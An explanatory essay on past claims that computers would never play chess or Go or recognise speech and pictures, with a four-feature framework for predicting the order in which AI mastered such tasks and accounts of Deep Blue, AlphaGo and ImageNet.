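# Tasks computers were said never to do, and what predicted the order in which AI did them

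## What was claimed, what counts as arrival, and the four task features

Since the 1950s, philosophers, computer scientists and journalists have said that computers would never do certain tasks, or not for a very long time. These included chess, Go, translation, driving and conversation, and AI systems now do most of them. The order was hard to foresee, even for specialists. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016), a fuller account of the same survey, gives median answers of 5.5 years for folding laundry and 35 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

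In December 2025, a system from the company Axiom solved all twelve of that year's Putnam mathematics problems, as Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) recounts. A year later, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) still treated it as news that robots could fold a single towel.

Four fairly mundane features of a task may be better predictors of when AI did it than anyone's sense of how hard it was: how many recorded examples exist, how well a machine can practise in simulation, how clearly someone can judge an attempt, and how much physical work the task involves. Testing this requires some definitions.

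### Three strengths of claim

An impossibility claim is a published statement that computers would never do a task, could not do it in principle, or would not do it for several generations. People who quote these claims decades later tend to treat all three kinds as the same, and so judge some claimants too harshly and others too leniently.

A task is impossible in principle if no computer could do it, however fast or well programmed. Some claims of this kind are true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Such a claim depends on its proof. Fifty years of failed attempts add little support, but one working machine refutes it, whatever the machine costs and whenever it appears. The exact wording of the claim also matters. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the saying that what is easy for people is hard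 for machines, discusses the thousands of "NP-complete" problems, for which there are strong mathematical reasons to expect permanent difficulty. According to the essay, researchers mostly respond by working on easier, approximate versions. A sound result about the exact task can therefore remain true even when a machine does the everyday version well enough.

A more modest claim is that no program anyone can imagine would do the task. This claim is about the ideas of its day, and it usually rests on the argument that the task needs some ability K, which nobody knows how to give a computer. A working machine refutes the claim but not necessarily the argument. If the machine has K, the claimant understood the task but underrated future engineers. If it works without K, the claimant misunderstood the task, which is the more interesting mistake.

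"Not for generations" is a forecast, so it can be tested only by when the task arrives. If a generation is 25 years and "generations" means at least two, the forecast fails when the task arrives within fifty years. That cut-off is a convention. A forecast that missed by five years was far better than one that missed by forty, so the size of the miss matters as much as whether the forecast failed.

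### When a task has arrived

Arrival is the point at which AI did the task, and for most tasks one can argue about that for an hour. Three dates settle most of the argument:

- **First demonstration:** a machine does the task at least once, in public or in a published experiment, under conditions its builders chose.
- **Skilled-human level:** a machine matches people who are good at the task, on the task as the claim described it.
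- **Ordinary service:** people with no tie to the builders rely on the machine routinely, with no hidden person doing the work.

Home robots show that a strong demonstration can still be far from ordinary service. In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes it had never seen. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) gives the company's figures of 121 folding sessions and 1,860 garments, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. That is a strong demonstration, but Sunday picked the homes from the waiting list for its own trial. Putting a robot on sale does not amount to ordinary service either. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), 1X sells its NEO robot with a company expert on call to remotely supervise the chores it cannot yet do alone, and a reviewer found that it needed a remote operator for most tasks. The same survey cites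 a company-run test in which Figure AI's robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes.

Widespread use can also come long after a machine performs a task well. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes such delays as typical because supporting infrastructure and commercial rollout take years even when few people doubt the technology.

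Tasks are best ordered by the date AI reached the level of a skilled human. The date of a first demonstration depends on how favorable the conditions were, and the date of ordinary service depends on price, law and public tolerance. Skilled-human level is also closest to what the claimants said computers would never achieve. However, someone has to decide who counts as skilled. Grace and colleagues set the bar for laundry at the median clothing store employee and the bar for the Putnam mathematics competition at the best human entrants, so mathematics came first even though its bar was much higher.

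Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the public collection of the system's proofs, records eight problems solved by the end of the contest and four in the following days. At ten points each, the first eight are worth 80 points. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best human that year scored 110 out of 120. A strict judge would therefore date the achievement a few days after the exam, but this doesn't change the order of the tasks.

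The forecasts use another date, which is when a task becomes feasible. The survey team counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, should it choose to. In defining human-level AI, the team told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", as AI Impacts records. Nobody can directly observe when a task becomes feasible. That may happen a year or more before any demonstration, and there may be no demonstration if no lab attempts the task. A forecast can therefore look slightly too early without being wrong, though allowing for an extra year would not close a gap like the one between laundry and mathematics.

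### The four features and their ratings

Each feature gets a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The ratings are one author's judgments, not taken from a published source, and a reader could reasonably change some of them by a point.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability | almost no machine-readable examples | thousands | millions or more |
| Simulability | practice only in the real world | a partial simulator | an exact simulator |
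| Evaluation clarity | judges disagree, or the verdict takes years | a usable proxy score | an exact automatic verdict |
| Embodiment | symbols only | sensing or steering, without handling objects | handling objects |

**Data availability** is the number of recorded examples of people doing the task, in a form a machine can learn from. Unscanned books don't count. A total between the thousands and the millions scores 1. For instance, *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a large collection of two-handed household work. If a demonstration lasts about a minute, 1,500 hours is about 90,000 examples, which is a lot for robotics but still scores 1.

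Games that a machine plays against itself count toward a different feature, **simulability**, which is how faithfully a machine can practise the task inside a computer, without the real world or real people. AI Impacts cites an estimate that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played about a hundred million games against itself by 2016, while Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Go gets a 2 because its rules define the game completely. *Learning to Fold* (2026) gives a prizewinning team's account of the LeHome Challenge, a 2026 garment-folding contest that ran its first round in a simulator and then tested the best eight teams' methods on a physical robot in Vienna. Garment folding gets a 1 because the simulator was good enough to choose the finalists but not to replace the physical final.

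**Evaluation clarity** is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone or something can judge an attempt right or wrong. Mathematics covers the whole scale, from 0 to 2. Referees spent four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were only "99% certain" of it. Producing a version that a computer could check took another decade of work. Kung and colleagues use this story to explain the appeal of Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. Prose proofs of that difficulty rate 0 and Lean proofs rate 2. Problems with a single final answer rate 1. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compares such answers with the correct one and agrees with the true label 99.65% of the time, but the score is a proxy because a model can sometimes reach the right answer without really solving the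 problem.

Even Lean checks only the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem, and Dekoninck and colleagues leave that to an author who knows Lean.

The rating applies to the real task, not a simulation of it. In LeHome's simulator, an attempt passed or failed based on the distances between marked points on the garment. In Vienna, a jury scored the folding and gave partial credit for, say, a single sleeve. Folding therefore rates 1, though the simulated version would rate 2.

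**Embodiment** is how much a task requires sensing, moving through and handling the physical world. Reading a sentence involves only symbols, following the same sentence spoken across a noisy room involves sensing, and folding the paper it is written on involves handling. This is the crudest of the four scales. Passing an object from one robot hand to the other and handling cloth both rate 2, but in the simulated tests of *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), leading AI models succeeded on 77% of the handover tasks and 36% of the cloth tasks.

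### Two ratings for each task

Anyone who rates these tasks in 2026 knows which ones AI did early and can easily skew the ratings to fit. Data availability is the easiest feature to skew. A task that machines have mastered will have plenty of recorded examples, often because the project that mastered it collected them.

Each task is rated twice, once for the year of the claim and once for the year before it reached skilled-human level. For tasks that have not reached that level, the later ratings are from late 2026. Both sets use only facts that a person could have looked up at the time. The earlier ratings are closer to a real prediction, but they may be decades out of date by the time the task reaches that level. The later ratings are more current but less trustworthy as predictions, because engineers build datasets and simulators for problems that already look close to solved. Where the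 two sets disagree about the order, the earlier set is the fairer test of whether the order could have been predicted.

### Counting pairs

With so few cases, a correlation coefficient would lend the result a precision it doesn't have. The pair count is simpler. Take every possible pair of tasks, ask which one a predictor would put first, and mark it right, wrong or tied. High ratings for data, simulability and evaluation should bring a task forward, and a high embodiment rating should push it back. Here are three invented tasks, with invented numbers:

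| Task | Arrived | Data | Embodiment | Expert's estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a crossword | 2000 | 2 | 0 | 20 years away |
| Name a bird from its song | 2010 | 1 | 1 | 5 years away |
| Trim a hedge | 2020 | 1 | 2 | 10 years away |

Three tasks make three pairs. Data availability correctly puts the crossword before the birdsong and the hedge but cannot separate those two, so it scores two right, none wrong and one tie. Embodiment gets all three right. The expert correctly put the birdsong before the hedge but expected both to come before the crossword, and so scores one right and two wrong.

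The features are scored on a three-step scale, which produces many ties, while estimates in years produce hardly any, so the features more often give no prediction for a pair. A predictor that tied every pair would never be wrong but would be useless, so all three numbers have to appear together.

Nine cases make 36 pairs, but the pairs provide less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would, because each task appears in eight pairs and one wrong date can change eight results. Tasks that have not arrived rank after all those that have.

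### Which nine cases

The cases are chess; Go; recognising speech and pictures; translation; driving; conversation; writing poems, songs and novels; mathematical proof; and folding laundry and other manual work. The rule was to look for a well-known published claim that gave a reason and concerned a task definite enough for someone to say when a machine had done it. The cases also had to vary, because a list of only board games and writing tasks could not show whether embodiment affected the order. Laundry is included partly for that reason.

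Choosing cases this way favors impossibility claims that failed, since failure is largely what made them famous. Perlin's *The future history of AI* lists things that everybody knew AI would never do "until it did", among them chess, handwriting recognition, ping-pong and Go, so it leaves out any claim that has held up. The nine cases have much the same problem. They can show the order in which these claims failed, but not how often impossibility claims fail.

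A subtler bias comes from what researchers find interesting. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that tasks easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, get little discussion, and so do tasks hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Stock prediction would rate very well on three of the four features, because there are decades of price records, the market shows exactly how accurate each prediction was, and the job involves no physical objects. Yet the essay reports essentially no progress on it. Tasks like this could be evidence against the four features, but the nine cases don't include any.

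The 32 survey milestones partly avoid this problem. Grace and colleagues wrote them in 2016, before anyone knew how they would turn out, so failure played no part in the choice. But they developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers, and the list still leans towards what such researchers found worth asking about.

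## Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AlphaGo did not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol until 2016, despite how similar the games look as tasks for a computer. A programmer can write the complete rules of either game in a few pages of code, and those rules determine who has won. Neither game requires good eyesight or dexterity, since someone else can move the pieces.

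### What people said about chess

The most famous forecast about chess came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who said in 1957 that a digital computer would be world champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The forecast was thirty years too early.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged that forecast in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reported that the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and added, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

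People soon treated that remark about 1965 as a claim about all future computers. After Richard Greenblatt's program MacHack beat Dreyfus, a self-described rank amateur, the best-seller *Future Shock* reported that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called this a distortion. But the day after Deep Blue's win, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had put up with this for 35 years and had always thought computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

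Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but the rest of what he wrote was bolder than he made it sound in 1997. In 1965 he argued that a good player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before working through any moves, guided by a background awareness of the whole position. He thought a program, lacking this awareness, had to score positions by formula, and that this scoring was circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead and who is attacking, which in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. In his view, a program would play crudely if it treated each factor separately, but would never finish if it followed every connection. He wrote that the limits of a chess program that relies on rules of thumb then become "a matter of principle".

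Dreyfus's 1972 book classed chess and Go together as "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable". He described MacHack's recent run of tournament losses as just what one would expect, given the limitations of digital computers. But he conceded that how far such programs could go was "an empirical question".

Dreyfus claimed that the kind of program people knew how to write would stall well short of mastery because it lacked an ability that nobody could program, not that no computer could play chess. His opponents at the time read him much the same way. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed.

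In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be just a chess program. It might turn down a game, he wrote, because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

After Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that the prediction had already failed, since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" He still thought Hofstadter had a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which no pure chess program could do. Davis accepted that a later program might win anyway, and one did the next year. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*,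 McDermott (1997) admits to having told an introductory AI class after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a tree. The current position was the root, and each legal move was a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. The program followed the branches for some number of moves and rated the positions where it stopped with a scoring function, a formula that added up factors such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for itself.

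Suppose a program can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to B, leading to scores of +1 and 0 for the program, so B guarantees at least 0. The first reply to A that the program checks leads to −3. The program can drop A without checking any other reply, because the opponent would choose that reply or one that is worse for the program. This shortcut, called pruning, lets a program look up to about twice as far ahead in the same time.

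According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few dozen before he had to choose a move. In a 1999 survey of game programs, the computer scientist Epstein reported that Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 billion positions in three minutes and followed some lines more than 30 moves deep.

Deep Blue's 1997 win depended on more than speed. According to Epstein, the machine had the same special-purpose hardware as the one that lost in 1996, but more knowledge. IBM's team had improved the scoring function and added statistics on how grandmasters had opened 600,000 games. One later argument is that this collection of games was what Deep Blue had needed to succeed. The machine also had a table of every position with five or fewer pieces.

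The match ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Kasparov lost narrowly, by two wins to one with three draws (Washington Examiner, 1997, *Be Afraid*). He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and his adviser Frederic Friedel said on the NewsHour that twenty grandmasters in the auditorium had missed the draw too. According to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, human champions drew matches with the programs Deep Fritz in 2002 and Deep Junior in 2003. A strict judge might therefore say that AI reached skilled-human level in chess some years after 1997, but that would still be well before it did so in Go.

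Deep Blue won without the ability that Dreyfus thought a master needed. He had noticed that MacHack once examined 26,000 positions for a single move, while a person can consider only 100 or 200, and he inferred that people must be doing something else. He was probably right about people, but he was wrong about what chess requires. Deep Blue examined roughly two million times as many positions as MacHack had, and its deep search made up for its crude formula for evaluating them. If the formula overlooks a threat, the threat usually shows up a few moves deeper in the search as a lost piece, which even a crude formula can count.

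Hofstadter at first dismissed the result. The Dish quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Much later, in an interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Deep Blue and the Go programs among the "unreachable goals" whose achievement had shaken his beliefs.

### Why the same method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more territory than the other. Two months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) presented Go as the game at which humans could still beat computers. David Fotland, whose program The Many Faces of Go was among the strongest, said there that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told the newspaper that "it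 may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", perhaps longer. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

These two remarks often appear side by side as failed predictions, which is unfair to Fotland. He was talking about a method, and he was right that it wouldn't work: nobody has mastered Go with a fast search and a handwritten scoring formula. Hut did make a forecast, and the evidence at the time supported it. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses a test game from August 1998 in which Fotland's program received a 29-stone handicap, while handicaps between people rarely exceed nine.

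The usual explanation is that Go has too many moves. Epstein gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position in chess and 250 in Go, and the difference compounds quickly. The length of a game comes from the Taipei Times (2006), and the rest is arithmetic, with no pruning:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per position | 35 | 250 |
| Positions six moves ahead | 1.8 billion | 244 trillion |
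| Time to check them at Deep Blue's top speed | 6 seconds | 8½ days |
| Moves in a typical game | 70 | 200 |

That is less decisive than it looks. In three minutes Deep Blue could check about 59 billion positions, enough to cover every line of chess about seven moves deep. At the same speed, a Go machine would get between four and five moves deep. Perfect pruning would extend these depths to about fourteen moves in chess and nine in Go. A Go program that could look nine moves ahead and tell good positions from bad ones would probably have played respectably.

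No one could write a function that told good Go positions from bad ones. A chess formula can start by counting a queen as worth more than a pawn. In Go, Epstein points out, the rules make every stone of a color identical, so a stone's importance comes entirely from its position, and experts knew of thousands of relevant features without understanding how they interact. Searching further ahead could not make up for a crude formula, because, as the Taipei Times explains, a slightly bad move in Go may do its damage too late for any feasible search to reach.

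This is the circle Dreyfus described for chess, where it turned out not to matter much, but it was the main obstacle in Go for decades. A Taiwanese prize worth well over a million dollars was on offer to the first program to beat three of the island's best teenage players before 2000. Epstein reports that Go programmers had generally accepted that the prize would expire unclaimed.

### Playing the game to the end

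A program doesn't need to judge an unfinished game if it can finish it. Rémi Coulom built his program Crazy Stone on that idea in 2006, and other strong programs soon copied it. To choose a move, the program repeats a short routine millions of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow a path through the moves tried so far, mostly choosing those with good records but sometimes a neglected one.
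2. At the end of the path, add one new move to the tree.
3. From there, play random moves for both sides until the game is over.
4. Count the territory to see who won, and add the result to the record of every move on the path.

If one candidate move leads to a win in 54% of these random games and another in 48%, the first is probably better. Both sides play equally badly, so on average the side with the better position wins more often. The program keeps returning to moves with good records, so its search tree grows deeper along promising lines. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

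In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei quotes Peter Norvig of Google explaining that nobody can stop a Go game after twenty moves and say with certainty who is ahead, so the program plays on to the end, and "Then we know for sure who won." Simulated games thus replaced the missing scoring function. A machine could evaluate any position from the rules of Go if it was fast enough to play the position out enough times.

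Go programs improved quickly but did not reach the top level. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published about ten years after Deep Blue's win, reported that a new algorithm could beat strong human players. According to an early version of Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, programs had reached the level of good advanced amateurs on a nine-by-nine board, but not on the full one. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, after running about 360 million random games during the match. That doesn't count as skilled-human level, because no professional of Ishida's top rank played a serious game against a computer without giving it a handicap until 2016.

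*Go-Bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still described Go as unconquered and suggested that randomness might let computers master it. Randomness brought programs most of the way there. But programs that estimate win rates from random games can be badly wrong in the positions that decide games between experts, because random play almost never finds the one exact sequence that saves a group of stones.

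### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, kept the tree search and improved how it evaluated moves and positions. Its AlphaGo system used two neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training.

The move-choosing network takes in a board and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human players' moves, using a database of millions of them, according to a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The network then improved by playing against copies of itself. It lets a search concentrate on a handful of the 250 legal moves.

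The position-judging network estimates each side's chance of winning from the board. DeepMind trained it on positions from AlphaGo's games against itself, each labeled with the eventual winner. It learned the scoring function that nobody had been able to write. During a game, AlphaGo combined the network's estimates with the results of quick playouts.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia. Hut had predicted that it would take a hundred years for a computer to win at Go, but it took 19. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told the Times reporter in 2016.

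Dreyfus's argument holds up better for Go than for chess. In 1972 he wrote that programs needed something corresponding to a master's way of seeing parts of the board as promising or threatening, which fairly describes what AlphaGo's move-choosing network supplies. But he was wrong to think that digital computers could not have it. AlphaGo also does not support Hofstadter's idea that such skill needs general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the Times that AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules.

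In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It used a single network both to suggest moves and to predict who would win. The network began with random settings, so its first games were almost random. Before each move, a tree search used the network's guesses to look ahead, and it usually chose a somewhat better move than the network's own first choice. Training then pushed the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner more accurately. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

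### The simulator was there all along

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence in the nine cases that an exact simulator can replace data. Human games had given the first AlphaGo a head start, but AlphaGo Zero did not need them. This works only because a simulated game of Go is identical to a real one.

But the simulator was no better in 2017 than in 1997, and learning from self-play was not a new idea. Epstein describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had trained on millions of games against itself and in 1998 lost to the world champion by only eight points over 100 games. In 1999, Epstein concluded that neither brute force nor learning in advance of play would be enough for Go. Learning in advance turned out to be most of the solution, once researchers had networks large enough to read a 19-by-19 board, chips fast enough to train them, and a tree search that didn't need a handwritten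 formula. None of the four features measures these advances in technology.

The features therefore can't explain the 19-year gap between the two games. People who knew Go could explain it, at least roughly. Hut and Fotland expected computers to master Go after chess, and they knew why, although Hut's date was off by eighty years.

A finer scale for evaluation clarity might have helped. Chess and Go both get full marks on the current scale, but captured pieces in chess give a rough indication of who is winning during the game, while Go offers very few such signs before the end. The scale is unchanged because adding that distinction now would mean fitting it to a known answer.

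### Task records

For first demonstrations, Dreyfus mentions Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, which played on a full-size board, and Wikipedia credits Albert Zobrist with the first Go program, in 1968. The dates for ordinary use are less exact. Kasparov wrote some years after the match that a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters. In 2003 he only tied his matches against two programs running on commercially available servers. By about 2018, Go players could download very strong free programs modeled on AlphaGo Zero.

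Data availability was the only rating that required judgment. In the 1970s nearly all recorded chess games were on paper, which doesn't count. By 1996 IBM had its 600,000 games, which scores 1 if each game counts as one example. Go scores 1 in both years, because internet servers were already saving games in 1997 and the millions of moves DeepMind used amount to tens of thousands of games or more. Counting each move as an example would raise both chess and Go to 2 in the year before arrival and leave them tied.

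The ratings for the years of the claims put Go ahead of chess on data, which is the wrong order. This is because the Go claim came 18 years after Hofstadter's, when far more material of every kind was digital. The table lists the rating for the year of the claim first. The chess ratings are the same for 1972 and 1979.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Dreyfus, 1972: intractable in practice; Hofstadter, 1979: not without general intelligence | Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years |
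| First demonstration | 1957 | 1968 |
| Skilled-human level | 1997 | 2016 |
| Ordinary service | about 2003 | about 2018 |
| Data availability | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Simulability | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Evaluation clarity | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Embodiment | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

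## Recognising speech and pictures

Unlike chess and Go, transcribing speech and naming the object in a photograph require a machine to sense the physical world, though not to handle anything in it, so they help show whether perception alone held machines back. Small children do both easily, which by Moravec's paradox should make them hard for computers. Yet AI could name objects in photographs about as well as a trained person by 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It matched people at transcribing speech in 2016 or some time later, depending on which human transcribers it is compared with.

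### Who said "never" and who said "not now"

A Bell Labs machine recognised spoken digits in 1952, according to slides from a speech-processing conference, ICASSP (2005). In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at the same laboratory, criticised the whole field in a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" The letter's summary, reproduced by the engineering society IEEE (2021), includes the sentence "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away."

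Pierce argued that people follow speech by getting a general sense of what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by picking out one word after another. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015), a short history named after Pierce's letter, repeats his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

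Pierce said that no machine would recognize speech without an ability that nobody knew how to provide, which is weaker than saying that computers would never do it. He said it was "far away" but gave no date. According to 古井, his letter led Bell Labs to stop its research on speech recognition, which it resumed only some years later.

The designers of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, claimed much less. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, defined one as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass but current programs fail. Yahoo, for example, asked people to read a distorted word before opening an email account. The designers argued that nobody could prove programs would always fail such a test, because the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They pointed out that most precisely stated AI problems, such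 as chess, had eventually been solved. They added that anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would have solved a useful problem.

Under their formal definition, a problem is hard if no current program solves a given share of its cases in a given time, and the AI community agrees that such a program would be hard to find. CAPTCHAs therefore relied on experts' judgments of difficulty, some of which were wrong. Asirra, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2007, asked users to pick out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People did this correctly 99.6% of the time, and Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra*, expected computers to fail "barring a major advance in machine vision". Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets, mentions an informal poll in which vision experts thought that exceeding 60% accuracy on single photographs would be difficult without such an advance.

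A program that classifies 60% of photographs correctly has about a 0.2% chance (0.6¹²) of getting all twelve right. About a year later, Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* described a program that classified 82.7% correctly, enough to pass the whole test about one time in ten. The program used standard classifiers trained on color and texture, so no major advance was needed.

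Distorted text remained an effective test until about 2013, when *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of Google's own puzzles. Text CAPTCHAs are vulnerable by design because a program has to produce each puzzle along with its answer, and von Ahn and colleagues insisted that the program's code be public. Anyone trying to break the test can therefore generate as many practice examples as they like.

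### How a network learns to label a picture

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three for each dot, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, slide small grids of adjustable numbers, called weights, across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. A high total means the patch resembles the pattern the weights encode, perhaps an edge. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as fur or a wheel. The last layer gives a score to every possible label.

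Suppose an untrained network is given a picture of a dog and scores "cat" 2.0, "dog" 1.0 and "fox" 0.1. The training program turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives 66%, 24% and 10%. The target is 100% for "dog" and 0% for the others. The program corrects each score in proportion to the difference between its probability and its target, so it pushes "dog" up in proportion to 0.76, "cat" down in proportion to 0.66 and "fox" down in proportion to 0.10.

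The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, a method called backpropagation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through a million or so labeled pictures, the weights encode patterns that separate dogs from foxes, though nobody has described either animal to the program. Researchers then test the network on pictures it has not seen.

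### ImageNet and the 2012 result

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by meaning, collected candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check them. Li first considered hiring students, but calculated that they would need 90 years. By August 2014 the collection had about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

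The annual contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training. The main earlier contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. Each ImageNet photograph had one official label but might show several objects, so a program could make five guesses and was marked wrong only if none matched the label. The winning error rates for 2011 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 rate comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

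| Contest | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was a convolutional network. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so nearly all of that year's progress came from one team. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

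The human error rate usually compared with these numbers, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators label test photographs from the full list of 1,000 categories. One practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of that annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct category as an option. People also had trouble telling apart 120 breeds of dog.

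In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft paper, reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. That figure came from a sample of 1,500 pictures, so chance alone could have moved it by about a point in either direction, and the result was effectively a draw. ResNet's 3.57% later that year was a clearer win, so AI reached the level of a skilled human in 2015 whichever result is used. The Microsoft paper warned that its result did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014, and accuracy on the hardest category was still only 59%. The difficult categories included ordinary objects such as hooks and water bottles.

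### Did speech recognition match people?

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. A scorer compares the machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by people, adds up the wrong, missing and extra words, and divides by the number of words in the reference. This treats all errors alike. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives an example in which turning "I was at home" into "I was not at home" scores 25%, the same as leaving out "at".

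In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human accuracy in transcribing two standard sets of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat. To measure human accuracy, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added the test recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly batch without comment. One transcriber typed each recording and another corrected the result.

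IBM's researchers thought the resulting human error rates looked high and ran their own comparison. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three transcribers listened to the recordings several times, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth checked their work.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
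| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
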